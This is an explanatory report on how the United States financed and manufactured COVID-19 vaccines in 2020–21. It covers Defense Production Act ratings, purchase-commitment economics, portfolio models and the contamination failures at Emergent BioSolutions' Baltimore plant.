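Agencies began meeting in the spring of 2020 to discuss such side effects, and HHS later gave its staff a template for judging how a proposed rating would affect other contracts. The meetings covered materials that very different users share, such as liquid oxygen, which hospitals, water-treatment plants and rocket launch sites all use, and resin, which is needed for both syringes and firehoses.

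### Fixed prices and missing capacity

Bown's more fundamental criticism is that the system may have made the shortages worse. When a material is scarce, its price normally rises, and suppliers add production lines in the hope of higher profits. But under the act, a supplier cannot charge a rated customer extra for going first. If the price was too low and suppliers expected the ratings to last, they had less reason to expand.

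Bown offers this as a possibility but has no measurement of it. The rule forbids suppliers from charging rated customers more than comparable unrated ones, but it does not by itself stop them from raising prices for everyone. Existing contracts and fear of being accused of profiteering might have prevented that in practice, so the argument is plausible. Its importance depends on how far prices would otherwise have risen.

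Another reason not to build new production lines was that demand for specialized vaccine supplies would fall once the pandemic ended, so a new line might never earn back its cost. Some of the strain came from the vaccine makers' own choices. AstraZeneca chose to use the same equipment and supplies in all 20 plants that made its vaccine worldwide. This helped keep the product consistent, but it concentrated demand on one supplier, Pall, which other vaccine makers were also using.

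The government also could not use ratings to order an expansion. Bown reads the HHS rules as obliging a firm to supply only as much as it had provided over the previous two years. In the current text, this limit appears in an exception for goods that a company makes for its own use, so it may be narrower than he suggests. The difference matters little in practice, because a supplier can refuse to make something it doesn't sell and must refuse a delivery date it can't meet.

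Expanding supply required money, and relatively little went to the makers of these materials. In October 2020, the government gave Cytiva, a supplier to many of the vaccine companies, a rated contract with about $32 million to expand production of cell-culture materials, mixing bags and bioreactors. Bown thinks the money helped but was probably not enough.

Suppliers paid for most of their expansion themselves, according to FreightWaves. MilliporeSigma invested about $70 million to double its capacity by the end of 2021, long after the first 200 million American doses. Bown argues that the government should have signed contracts requiring suppliers to add capacity, as it had done with the vaccine makers. The government would first have had to know which materials would run short, and in October 2020 nobody had yet made an mRNA vaccine on a commercial scale.

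### Complaints from India and Europe

The ratings drew little foreign attention until the Biden administration publicized them. Fortune (2021) reported that at a briefing in February 2021, Tim Manning, who led the White House's work on COVID-19 supplies, presented the extension of Pfizer's rating as a promise to step in at bottlenecks. Other governments and manufacturers interpreted this as the United States taking scarce equipment for itself.

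Mahima Datla, who ran the Indian manufacturer Biological E, said in March that American suppliers were warning that they might not be able to fill foreign orders because of the Defense Production Act (Financial Times, cited in Scofield (2021), *Indian Vaccine Manufacturers U.S. Use of Wartime Export Controls Threatens World Vaccine*). In April, Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India, publicly asked Washington to lift its "embargo" on raw materials. The German company CureVac also raised the problem, and President Macron of France accused the United States of banning exports of vaccine ingredients. Citeline's *Of Patents And Production* reports that the head of the American biotechnology industry's trade group called the act "misguided".

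The White House denied that it was restricting exports, and Bown agrees that there was no ban. He and a colleague found that American shipments of vaccine supplies to the Serum Institute rose for several months while the ratings were in force. Bown and Bollyky (2021) argue that global shortages led to the ratings, not the reverse, but that critics could assume the worst because the contract terms were secret. A foreign manufacturer whose order was late could not tell whether the supplier had put a rated order ahead of its own or had too many orders to fill.

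Datla's complaint was more careful than Macron's, and the rules support it. A supplier with too few bags to fill every order must serve American rated orders first, so an Indian plant could lose its place in line without any official restricting exports. Gillette said the program was obliged to make sure companies used the act only for US government orders. How often Indian plants were displaced is unclear. ABEC, which was supplying the Serum Institute with bioreactors for Novavax's vaccine, told FreightWaves that the act had had "little to no impact" on its business.

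The US government responded first by working on supplies with the European Commission, starting in March 2021, and with India, starting in April. Over the next two months it sent some materials to the Serum Institute and CureVac. On 4 June it removed the ratings from its contracts with AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, none of which had an authorized vaccine in the United States. It kept the ratings on its contracts with Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson.

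Novavax welcomed the loss of its rating, even though it had repeatedly complained of shortages. It also relied on plants abroad, whose orders had no American priority. Bown suggested that the company's American plants may already have had what they needed, and that it may have worried less about its own rating than about AstraZeneca's. Removing the ratings would then have let Novavax's foreign plants move up the queue. He expected little effect on the overall shortage, because demand for the scarce equipment would stay the same and so would the supply.

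## What did the advance purchase commitments buy?

Priority ratings could help a company only after it had decided to make a vaccine in bulk. The government used purchase commitments to get companies to decide sooner. Between July and October 2020, it agreed to pay a total of about $8.75 billion for the first 100 million doses of each of six vaccines. Five of the six companies could collect payments before authorization, so the government stood to lose money if their vaccines failed. Pfizer would receive nothing until it delivered authorized doses. The early payments probably did more to speed up production than the promises to buy, because any company with a working vaccine could expect to find buyers.

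### Why companies wait

A vaccine maker has to spend heavily before it sells anything, and a government that is its main customer can then force a price too low to recover that spending. Suppose a company spends $400 million on a plant that can make 100 million doses, and each dose then costs $1 to produce. The company needs $5 a dose to break even. But once the plant is built, it is better off selling at $2 than closing, and a buyer who knows this can offer $2. The company would then lose $300 million, so if it expects such an offer, it will not build the plant.

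Economists call this a hold-up problem. An informal promise to pay a fair price does not solve it, because the government has a reason to break the promise once the plant exists. Companies had seen something similar as the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009–10 waned, when some governments withdrew funding and left manufacturers unable to recover their investments, according to Bown.

Bown traces the idea of an advance market commitment to the economist Michael Kremer, who published on it in 2001 and wrote a book about it with Rachel Glennerster in 2004. They wanted to encourage companies to develop vaccines for diseases such as malaria, whose victims were mostly too poor to attract drug companies. A sponsor makes a legally binding promise to buy a minimum quantity at a good, subsidized price from whichever companies produce a qualifying vaccine. Once the subsidy runs out, the companies must keep selling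 at a capped price close to the cost of production. A pilot program used this method to buy pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries.

Each of the 2020 vaccine deals tied the government to a single company, although people often describe them as advance market commitments. Kremer and Glennerster were part of a team of economists who advised governments during the pandemic. The team's paper, *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021), gives reasons why a market-wide commitment would have been hard to arrange in 2020. Government lawyers and purchasing staff did not know the method, and another country could have lured away a successful supplier by offering slightly more.

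### What it takes to make a company build early

Push funding pays for a company's plant or trials whatever the result, and pull funding pays only for a successful product. A company relying on pull funding alone will build before the results are in only if the possible reward makes up for the risk of failure:

smallest commitment = cost of the plant ÷ chance of success

Ahuja and colleagues apply this to a $400 million plant that can make 100 million doses. If the vaccine has a 20 percent chance of success, the commitment must be at least $2 billion, or $20 a dose. At 5 percent, it must be at least $8 billion, or $80 a dose. The calculation leaves out the cost of making the doses and assumes that the company needs only to break even on average.

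It also assumes that the company earns nothing extra by waiting. If the company can build after the trial and sell at the same price, it will wait, because it then pays for the plant only if the vaccine works. With a 20 percent chance of success, waiting cuts the expected cost of the plant from $400 million to $80 million. To make building early worthwhile, early doses would have to bring in $1.6 billion more than late ones. With a fixed price and no deadline, they bring in nothing extra. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022), a review by members of the same team, gives the example of a company that sells vaccine for a billion people at $40 each. The company earns $40 billion whether delivery takes a month or a year, but delivering in a month requires 12 times the capacity.

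Contract deadlines are hard to enforce. AstraZeneca delivered only a third of the 300 million doses it owed the European Union by the agreed date. The EU sued for €10 per dose for each day of delay, but the judge relaxed the deadlines and capped the penalty at €10 per dose in total.

Pull funding can also be expensive when a government wants several companies to build and cannot tell which are likely to succeed. Suppose it wants two companies to each build a $400 million plant, one with a 20 percent chance of success and the other with a 5 percent chance, and it must offer them the same price. The table extends the example from Ahuja and colleagues to compare the government's expected costs.

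| Funding | Paid toward the two plants | Price or bonus per successful dose | Expected payments for doses | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push only | $800 million | None | None | $800 million |
| 85% push, the rest pull | $680 million | $12 | $300 million | $980 million |
| Pull only | None | $80 | $2 billion | $2 billion |

With pull funding alone, the government must offer $80 to attract the weaker company, so the stronger one can expect to collect $1.6 billion for a plant that cost $400 million. Push funding avoids this windfall, but a company that risks none of its own money has little reason to control costs or abandon a failing project. Push funding also attracts companies with no realistic chance of success. In mid-2020 the team suggested that governments pay 85 percent of the cost upfront and offer a bonus for doses delivered within a set period.

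### The six production deals

The sums and terms in the next table come from GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), and the exact dates come from Bown. Only Pfizer's and Moderna's prices are contract prices. The other prices are the sum divided by the number of doses, so they may include the cost of trials or setting up production.

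| Company | Date in 2020 | Sum | Doses | Price per dose | Paid before authorization | If the vaccine failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novavax | 6 July | $1.6 billion | 100 million | About $16 | Milestone payments | Government could end the deal and negotiate payment for work done |
| Pfizer | 21 July | $1.95 billion | 100 million | $19.50 | Nothing | Government owed nothing |
| Sanofi and GSK | 30 July | $1.8 billion | 100 million | About $18 | Milestone payments | Same as Novavax |
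| Johnson & Johnson | 5 August | $1 billion | 100 million | About $10 | Milestone payments | Full price for finished doses, part of the price for unfinished ones |
| Moderna | 11 August | $1.2 billion | 100 million | $12.25, plus $3.00 if authorized by 31 January 2021 | Milestone payments | Government could cancel all or part of the contract |
| AstraZeneca | 28 October | $1.2 billion | 100 million | About $12 | Milestone payments | Payment for the share of work done, plus reasonable closing costs |

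AstraZeneca's price is uncertain because GAO lists 100 million doses for $1.2 billion and a separate contract for 200 million more, while Bown lists $1.2 billion for all 300 million, which would make the price $4 per dose. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine required only one dose, so it cost about $10 per person, compared with $39 for Pfizer's.

These deals came on top of earlier awards for development. GAO puts the government's total awards to the six companies from March to November at $12.8 billion. Ahuja and colleagues describe the 2020 deals overall as mostly push funding. They doubt that the purchase promises gave companies much more reason to invest, since a company with a safe and effective vaccine could expect to sell it for as much or more without them. But the promises reduced uncertainty and may have helped companies get financing and cooperation from suppliers.

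### Moderna and Pfizer

Moderna received its money in stages. HHS awarded it $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development work, with milestones at which officials could decide whether to continue. It received $53 million in May to expand manufacturing and $472 million in July for its phase 3 trial. The government had committed $955 million before it ordered any doses for the public. The August contract for 100 million doses paid Moderna as it made progress toward them, and program officials said this helped the company's cash flow.

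The $3.00 bonus brought the contract's potential value to $1.525 billion, the figure Bown uses. Moderna beat the deadline by 44 days and qualified for the full $300 million. The bonus probably did not change the authorization date much, because the phase 3 trial had already begun when Moderna signed the contract and the company could not control how quickly infections accumulated. Ahuja and colleagues oppose very large bonuses for speed because companies would be gambling on events outside their control. They prefer contracts for production capacity, which a company can promise more reliably. Moderna's bonus depended on the date of authorization and did not reward faster production, although production limited supply from mid-December.

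Pfizer's contract was much simpler. The government would pay $19.50 for each of the first 100 million doses as Pfizer delivered them, but only after the FDA authorized the vaccine. If Pfizer stopped development because of poor safety or efficacy results, the government could end the agreement at no cost. Pfizer had already begun human trials without American government money, although its German partner, BioNTech, received €475 million from public sources in Europe for manufacturing and late-stage trials.

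The break-even formula roughly estimates what Pfizer's contract was worth as an incentive. The model Ahuja and colleagues used gave an mRNA vaccine in phase 3 a 21.6 percent chance of success. At those odds, a $1.95 billion commitment would justify risking about $420 million on early production, before counting the cost of the doses. Pfizer also expected to sell to other countries, so it might have risked that much without the contract. It did build capacity at its own risk, but the total for 2020 was about half the 40 million doses it had originally projected.

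The government paid Pfizer nothing in advance, but it also had less control over the company. Unlike Pfizer, the other five companies agreed that if they stopped making or selling their vaccine, or went bankrupt, they would license the formula and know-how so that someone else could make it for the government. This clause was of limited use because it did not apply if a company merely had manufacturing problems or raised its price, and another manufacturer would have needed time and expertise to take over.

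### How quickly the government signed

HHS made the first awards. After the program began, the Defense Department's contracting staff handled the large production deals on HHS's behalf. All but Moderna's were other transaction agreements, which let officials negotiate different terms with companies at very different stages of development. The Defense Department handled some of the agreements through Advanced Technology International, which manages a standing consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits for the department's medical needs.

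The award dates give a rough limit on how long negotiations within the program took, though they do not show when talks began. Novavax signed 52 days after the program's announcement, Pfizer after 67, Sanofi and GSK after 76, Johnson & Johnson after 82 and Moderna after 88. The government reached these five agreements, each worth at least $1 billion, within about 7 to 13 weeks. AstraZeneca's agreement took 166 days, although the company had received $413 million for development and manufacturing in May. Some of the others had also been working with HHS since the winter or early spring, so their production deals built on earlier work.

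The flexible agreements may have saved less time than people often assume. Moderna's production contract used standard clauses from the federal procurement rules, and the department signed it three weeks after Pfizer's agreement. The main change to those clauses cut the time the government could suspend work from 90 days to 30. One contract is not enough to tell how long the other five agreements would have taken under the ordinary rules, but those rules did not prevent a billion-dollar deal that summer.

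Having a contract already in place probably helped more. On 11 February 2020, one month after the virus's genome was released, HHS's medical emergency office amended a 2017 contract with Johnson & Johnson to add $21 million for early vaccine work. That was about seven weeks before the first agreement on HHS's list and two months before Sanofi and Moderna received their first awards.

### Should the government have spent three times as much?

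Athey and colleagues write that Operation Warp Speed spent $18 billion on six vaccine candidates when it should have spent more than three times as much on 27. The recommendation comes from a model by Ahuja and colleagues, which calculates the set of early investments in the 142 candidates in development in August 2020 that would have the greatest expected benefit after costs. The benefits are the deaths and economic losses avoided by starting vaccinations three months sooner.

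Each candidate has to clear four hurdles in the model. A COVID-19 vaccine must be possible at all (90 percent), the general technology must work (80 percent for most, 60 percent for mRNA), the particular version of it must work (80 percent), and the individual product must succeed (50 percent in phase 3, less at earlier stages). For an mRNA vaccine in phase 3, the result is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.216, or 21.6 percent

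Vaccines of the same type face the same first few hurdles, so they tend to fail together, and a mix of technologies therefore does better in the model. The most promising candidate has only a 28.8 percent chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 71 percent with the best five and 86 percent with the best fifteen.

In the model, early capacity costs $10 for each course (a full set of doses for one person) that a plant can make in a year. The best American portfolio would have had the capacity to make 462 million courses a month, enough for the entire population. Most of that capacity would probably have belonged to vaccines that failed, leaving an expected 98 million usable courses a month. The portfolio would have cost $55.5 billion, and its expected benefit was about $302 billion.

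The recommended $55.5 billion was more than three times the program's $18 billion, though the two figures are not quite comparable. The $18 billion was a ceiling, and the government had committed only about $13 billion by the end of 2020. The awards also covered trials and the purchase of doses, whereas the $55.5 billion covers only production capacity.

Ahuja and colleagues tested several of their assumptions. The costs in the next table follow from their capacity figures.

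| Assumption | Candidates | Capacity (million courses a month) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: capacity costs $10, vaccinations start three months sooner | 27 | 462 | $55.5 billion |
| Capacity costs $4 | 30 | 790 | $38 billion |
| Capacity costs $20 | 18 | 304 | $73 billion |
| Capacity costs $40 | 12 | 187 | $90 billion |
| Individual products half as likely to fail | 25 | 337 | $40 billion |
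| Vaccinations start six months sooner | 30 | 476 | $57 billion |

The best number of candidates varies a lot, but the recommended spending is at least twice $18 billion in every case. But the last dollars add relatively little. Half the baseline budget, about $28 billion spread over 18 candidates, would have produced 91 percent of the net benefit. In early 2021, the team estimated that following its recommendation would have let the United States finish vaccinating in March instead of July, a benefit of $167 billion.

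### Could more money have bought more vaccine?

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that factories could have expanded at a steady price. In 2020, many experts in industry and international organizations thought there were hard limits on how much capacity anyone could add in time. The shortages of reactor bags and filters suggest they were at least partly right. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that if such inputs are severely limited, countries will compete for capacity instead of doses, and extra spending will mostly move one buyer ahead of another. But capacity at the end of 2020 exceeded early forecasts, and Pfizer argued that earlier investment in its supply chain would have helped it expand sooner. Spending tens of billions of dollars more on vaccine plants might have achieved little without matching investment in their suppliers.

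The model's assumed success rates may also have been too low. Four of the program's six candidates eventually received American emergency authorization, and a fifth received a similar approval in Europe. If officials had good reason to expect this, they did not need 27 candidates. But the model counts a vaccine as successful only if its maker also reaches large-scale production quickly. By that standard, only Pfizer and Moderna clearly succeeded in early 2021, and two out of six is close to the model's odds for its best candidates. Even if officials chose well, there was still a case for building more capacity for those six.

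The model also assumes that a dollar of public spending costs society a dollar, although taxes can distort the economy and raise the cost. The politics were difficult too. In Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), Alex Tabarrok, a member of the team, writes that they met "sticker shock" everywhere they went, as they were advising rich countries to spend a total of $100 billion or more. Athey and colleagues suspect that officials also feared appearing to give handouts to drug companies or back failures.

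### Prices and windfalls

Backing more candidates can increase the profits of the strongest companies. Athey and colleagues work through a simplified program in which the government pays 85 percent of the cost of each plant and the same bonus to every successful company. With five candidates, the bonus has to be $33 per course to attract the weakest company, and the expected cost is $53.2 billion, $3.2 billion more than the plants. With fifteen candidates, the weakest company's chances are half as good, so the bonus doubles to $66 and the expected cost rises to $177 billion, $27 billion more than the plants. The government could reduce these extra profits by paying a larger share upfront or by negotiating separate prices, as it did in 2020.

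Prices in the first contracts were probably not far above cost. Ahuja and colleagues think that profit margins on the 2020 deals were modest, although the companies' full costs are not public. Later prices depended on the terms already set in each contract. Moderna's contract gave the government options on another 400 million doses at $16.50 each, and the government had exercised all of them by June 2021. The sums that Bown lists work out to an average of about $16.80 per dose. Pfizer's price rose from $19.50 in July 2020 to about $20 that December and about $24 in July 2021, an increase of roughly 25 percent.

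Kremer had worried that a buyer would force the price down after a company had invested. The price of Pfizer's vaccine instead went up after the vaccine had been shown to work. Defense officials told GAO that they expected competition between several vaccines to make price gouging unlikely, but in early 2021 only three were authorized, and one of those was in short supply.

By July 2021 the government had ordered 500 million doses for Americans from each company. Including all development funding, Moderna's doses cost about $19.30 each and Pfizer's about $21.70. Push funding therefore looks slightly cheaper in hindsight, but that comparison leaves out the companies whose vaccines did not arrive in time. The government's 2020 awards to Novavax, AstraZeneca, and Sanofi and GSK totaled about $5.3 billion. According to Bown, the evidence suggests that the government kept its commitments to them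 anyway, which should make companies more willing to trust such promises in the future.

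## How was capacity built before the vaccines were proven?

Companies began preparing factories in the spring and summer of 2020, months before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked. Starting early probably brought large-scale supply forward by three to seven months. Companies mostly converted existing factories, which took from two months to more than nine. The fastest conversion, at a plant in Baltimore, was also the worst failure. The plant began making vaccine before it had fixed problems that inspectors had found, and about three-quarters of its output was wasted.

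### From a busy factory to a stock of vaccine

Companies first had to find factory space. Experts told GAO that most vaccine factories were already in use before the pandemic, so companies had to displace other products or add new space. They could clear rooms in their own factories or reserve rooms at a contract manufacturer, a firm that makes drugs for other companies. They then had to buy tanks, pumps and filters and have technicians install and test them.

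The next step is technology transfer, in which the developer teaches a plant to make the product. The developer hands over its procedures and quality tests, often sends staff, and has the plant make practice batches until the results match the developer's. GAO described this step as difficult in November 2020, but by February 2021 many of the companies had finished it at their large plants. The plant then validates the process by showing that its full-size batches consistently meet the same standard.

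The FDA reviews a company's manufacturing process before it licenses a vaccine, so companies make some batches during their trials even on a normal schedule. Operation Warp Speed went much further and paid for full-scale production, and the doses were stored until the trial results came in. By January 2021, five of the six companies had started commercial-scale manufacturing, although only two had authorization.

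### What the overlap saved

Large-scale manufacturing normally follows the last trials, according to GAO. On 24 May 2020, Moderna received federal money to expand its manufacturing, and by the end of February 2021, 280 days later, American plants had supplied about 55 million doses of its vaccine. The table compares this with a rough estimate of when those doses would have arrived on the normal schedule, if Moderna had waited for authorization and then needed the same 280 days.

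| Schedule | Manufacturing begins | FDA authorizes the vaccine | About 55 million doses supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alongside the trials, as happened | 24 May 2020 | 18 December 2020 | End of February 2021 |
| After authorization | 18 December 2020 | 18 December 2020 | Late September 2021 |

The time saved is the length of the overlap:

time saved = date of authorization − date manufacturing began = 208 days

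That is almost seven months, which probably overstates the overlap. According to Bown, the May money paid for trial doses, which Moderna would have needed anyway, and the August contract let the company start setting up its commercial supply chain. Counting from that contract, the overlap was 129 days, a little over four months. A company on the normal schedule might also have started building when its trial results came out in November, which would reduce either figure by about a month.

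The comparison assumes that factories would have taken just as long to prepare after authorization. Money and partners might have been easier to find for a proven vaccine, but a later case suggests that this would not have helped much. In March 2021, Merck agreed to put Johnson & Johnson's vaccine into vials. The FDA had already authorized the vaccine and the government was paying, but the work still took seven months to start.

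### Reserved and borrowed factories

Five of the six companies relied on contract manufacturers for the American market. The table shows their arrangements in March 2021, as listed by GAO.

| Company | Bulk vaccine | Filling vials |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | Own plants | Own plants |
| Moderna | Lonza | Catalent, Baxter |
| Johnson & Johnson | Emergent BioSolutions, Merck (not yet active) | Catalent, Grand River Aseptic Manufacturing, PCI, Merck (not yet active) |
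| AstraZeneca | Emergent BioSolutions | AMRI, PCI |
| Novavax | AGC Biologics, Fujifilm Diosynth | Jubilant HollisterStier, Par |
| Sanofi and GSK | Fujifilm Diosynth | Not yet started |

Some of this capacity came from a reserve the government created after the 2009 flu pandemic. In 2012 BARDA, the HHS office that develops emergency medical products, set up centers that were supposed to have manufacturing space ready for a crisis. Emergent ran one in Baltimore, which made bulk vaccine for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. Texas A&M University and Fujifilm Diosynth ran another, which worked on Novavax's vaccine. BARDA also paid Grand River, a Michigan company outside the reserve, to set aside and expand its filling capacity. Grand River began work on Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in September 2020.

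Moderna arranged its own commercial production. It signed a long-term agreement with Lonza, whose New Hampshire plant made the bulk vaccine, and hired Catalent to fill vials in Indiana.

Pfizer made the whole vaccine itself, at three of its sites. A plant in Missouri made the DNA templates, one in Massachusetts used them to make messenger RNA, and one in Michigan enclosed the RNA in fat and filled the vials. But Pfizer moved production of its older medicines to contractors, including Catalent and Lonza, so it still relied on companies that its competitors were using.

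The government also helped with construction. The Army Corps of Engineers, which manages building projects for the military, assessed one vaccine plant and oversaw the addition of two production suites. It also supervised seven agreements to expand manufacturing, some for supplies such as glass vials and cell-culture materials. Its staff used their contacts in state and local government to help companies get permits. In early 2021 officials were helping Catalent add a filling line, and Pfizer was adding two at one of its sites.

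The plants also needed people to install and run the machines. Military flights and faster visas brought in foreign equipment and technicians, and the program arranged for 16 Defense Department employees to work in quality control at two vaccine plants until the companies could hire their own staff. Even a few trained quality-control workers can matter a great deal, because a plant cannot release a batch until someone has checked it. Companies still struggled to fill management jobs.

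None of these measures comes with a published estimate of the days it saved. The better evidence is how long particular conversions took:

| Plant | Job | Start | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent, Baltimore | AstraZeneca bulk vaccine | Federal contract, 24 May 2020 | First commercial batches in late July | About 2 months |
| Emergent, Baltimore | Johnson & Johnson bulk vaccine | Manufacturing agreement, 1 July 2020 | Johnson & Johnson agrees to start on 19 November | About 4½ months |
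| Merck, Pennsylvania | Filling Johnson & Johnson vials | March 2021 | Line in operation | About 7 months |
| Merck, North Carolina | Johnson & Johnson bulk vaccine | March 2021 | No output by the end of 2021 | More than 9 months |

Merck was an experienced vaccine maker with spare plants because it had abandoned its own COVID-19 vaccines. The government contributed $269 million and used the Defense Production Act, but Merck still had to refit the North Carolina plant for a new product. Emergent's plant started much faster because the government had paid to keep it ready, but it turned out to be unprepared.

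### The failure in Baltimore

The fullest account is *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Democratic staff wrote it and blamed the Trump administration for the contract, but they relied mainly on internal emails and briefings from the FDA and the two vaccine companies.

Federal officials knew about the problems before they hired Emergent. On 1 April 2020, BARDA found substantial evidence that the plant was violating good manufacturing practice, the federal rules on cleanliness, training and record-keeping in drug factories. The FDA inspected the plant that month and found that Emergent had not trained employees for their particular jobs or separated work areas well enough to prevent contamination. The government still awarded Emergent a $628 million contract on 24 May. Robert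 Kadlec, the HHS official in charge of emergency preparedness, later said that nobody had told him about these findings before the award.

AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson inspected the plant in June and also found weak controls against contamination. The FDA told Emergent on 11 June that it did not consider the company ready for commercial production. Sean Kirk, who ran Emergent's manufacturing, wrote to a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement" and that he had been warning senior executives for a few years. In July he assured AstraZeneca that the plant had suitable quality systems and a capable workforce.

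Both vaccine companies signed anyway, for a total of $656 million. AstraZeneca ordered 95 batches by April 2021, and Johnson & Johnson ordered 160 over two years. On 24 July, an AstraZeneca employee worried in an email that commercial production was about to start in a plant that the FDA considered unprepared, and Emergent made its first commercial batches within days.

Microbial contamination forced Emergent to abandon or reject seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine in October and November. AstraZeneca sent teams to help and concluded that poor cleaning was partly to blame. On 16 November, an outside consultant warned Emergent in writing that its work did not comply with good manufacturing practice. Three days later, Johnson & Johnson's executives agreed to begin production despite their own compliance director's concerns. By the end of December, contamination and equipment failure had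 ruined about 30 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

In February 2021, Emergent employees took warning tags off two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the facility, and put the tags back that evening. The consultant believed they did this to keep the inspectors from noticing a possible quality problem.

The contamination that stopped production was discovered on 5 March, when a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine failed a test. Emergent was making that vaccine in the same plant as AstraZeneca's, which had contaminated the batch. Both vaccines use a modified virus to carry genetic instructions into cells. Johnson & Johnson blamed staff for not decontaminating themselves or disposing of waste properly. The military's quality-control staff were still at the plant. They had planned to leave in mid-February but stayed because Emergent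 had not finished hiring.

Emergent informed HHS on 26 March. The government permanently ended AstraZeneca production at the plant on 11 April and halted Johnson & Johnson production on 16 April. Emergent resumed work on Johnson & Johnson's vaccine almost four months later, on 11 August. Six of the next 15 batches failed. The other nine were also unusable, according to a follow-up announcement by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

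| Production period | Vaccine | Doses released | Doses lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2021 halt | Johnson & Johnson | 165 million | 195 million |
| Before the April 2021 halt | AstraZeneca | 15 million | About 106 million |
| After the August 2021 restart | Johnson & Johnson | None | 225 million |
| Total | | 180 million | About 525 million |

Most of these "doses" were bulk vaccine that had not reached a vial, and some were batches that Emergent abandoned partway through. The often-quoted loss of 300 million doses covers only production before the halt. It includes 60 million AstraZeneca doses that expired in quarantine, which is a risk of stockpiling before authorization. The total of nearly 400 million in the May 2022 report also includes the first failures after the restart. *Emergent BioSolutions discarded ingredients for 400 million COVID-19 vaccines, probe finds* (Bruggeman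 and Pezenik, 2022, ABC News) reported that this total was more than five times what the company had previously disclosed.

HHS ended the contract in November 2021, after paying Emergent $330 million. It did not ask for the money back, because the FDA had released some of the doses and the government had donated them abroad.

### How much was haste to blame?

Haste made the losses much larger. Emergent started full-scale production while it was still trying to correct the faults that inspectors had found, so a single mistake could spoil an entire batch, which for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine meant about 15 million doses. Starting more slowly with a few test batches would probably have revealed the cleaning problems with far less vaccine lost.

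The rush also affected staffing. Emergent told HHS in the summer of 2020 that most of its temporary workers had little or no pharmaceutical experience. The plant's head of quality changed twice in eight months. The shortage of factories was probably one reason two such similar vaccines were made in one building, where poor hygiene could spoil both.

Regulators were under pressure as well. Peter Marks, the FDA's head of vaccines, told the subcommittee's staff that the agency had given Emergent some leniency. He also said it had been wrong to assume that the company's past experience would let it make these vaccines well. In *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, Simunaci reports that Slaoui compared the program in late 2020 to driving a racing car within its safety limits and said it had worked out which steps not to accelerate. At Emergent's Baltimore plant, however, production got ahead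 of quality control.

But more time alone might not have fixed the plant. Kirk's warnings predated the pandemic, and hiding the tags was dishonest, however busy the staff were. Emergent also had almost four months to fix the problems in 2021, yet everything it made afterward still went to waste. In early 2022, inspectors from the European Union, Canada and South Africa found that the plant still did not meet their standards. BARDA and the FDA had identified most of the weaknesses before the government signed the contract, so choosing another plant, or delaying production until Emergent passed an inspection, might have prevented much of the loss.

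### Six chances at a vaccine

Americans could still get vaccinated because the program had not depended on Emergent. Pfizer and Moderna supplied more than 360 million doses in the United States by the end of June 2021. Backing several companies is a form of insurance, and a simple calculation shows how much protection it can provide. Suppose that each of six vaccines has a 30 percent chance of success and that their results are independent. Then

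chance of at least one success = 1 − (0.7)⁶ = 0.88, or 88 percent

The 30 percent is only an assumption, and independence is optimistic, since vaccines of the same type tend to fail together. To see how much this matters, suppose that a technology has a 60 percent chance of working against the virus, and that each vaccine using it then has a 50 percent chance. Every vaccine still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the portfolio's chances change:

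| Portfolio of six vaccines | At least one succeeds | At least two succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 88% | 58% |
| Three technologies, two vaccines each | 83% | 56% |
| One technology for all six | 59% | 53% |
| All succeed or fail together | 30% | 30% |

The program's portfolio matched the second row, with two vaccines for each of three technologies. In this example, spreading the money this way raised the chance of getting at least one vaccine from 59 to 83 percent with the same number of companies, but the chance of getting at least two was only 56 percent. One vaccine might not have been enough, because each company's first large contract was for only 100 million doses, enough for 50 million people if each needed two shots.

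The program spread its risk more carefully across vaccine designs than across factories. In March 2021, Emergent's plant was the only one in the United States making bulk vaccine for either Johnson & Johnson or AstraZeneca. If each plant had a 20 percent chance of a disastrous failure, the chance of losing both vaccines to such failures would be 4 percent with separate plants (0.2 × 0.2) and 20 percent with a shared one. After the halt at Emergent, a plant in the Netherlands was the only source of bulk vaccine for the American factories that filled Johnson & Johnson's vials.

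This kind of insurance is wasteful by design. On average, 1.8 of the six vaccines in the example succeed, so the factories for the other 4.2 produce nothing useful unless someone can convert them. The German company CureVac built a supply chain for a billion doses from scratch, which went to waste when its vaccine failed in trials. The waste can still be worthwhile, because nobody could have known in mid-2020 which factories would not be needed.

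### Why Europe and India made more in 2021

The United States was the first country outside China to make 100 million doses, but the European Union's total production passed the American total in May 2021, and India's did so in June. By the end of the year, European plants had made more than 2.5 billion doses, Indian plants 1.6 billion, and American plants about 1 billion. Bown takes these figures from Airfinity, a data company that estimates production from deliveries and credits each dose to the place where its bulk vaccine was made. The estimates are imprecise, but the gaps are too large for that to change the ranking.

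Much of Europe's advantage came from the same two vaccines the United States was using. In 2021 BioNTech opened a new plant in Germany and hired five more contractors to fill vials, while Pfizer expanded in Belgium and started using a plant in Ireland. Moderna added a second Lonza plant in the Netherlands and one in Spain run by Rovi. Pfizer and Moderna expanded in the United States too, but by much less. European plants supplied nearly three times as many doses of Pfizer's vaccine as American plants did.

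India's output came mostly from the Serum Institute, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine and produced 40 percent more doses than all the American plants combined. The United States supplied 4 million doses of that vaccine in 2021, because the FDA had not authorized it and Emergent had stopped making it.

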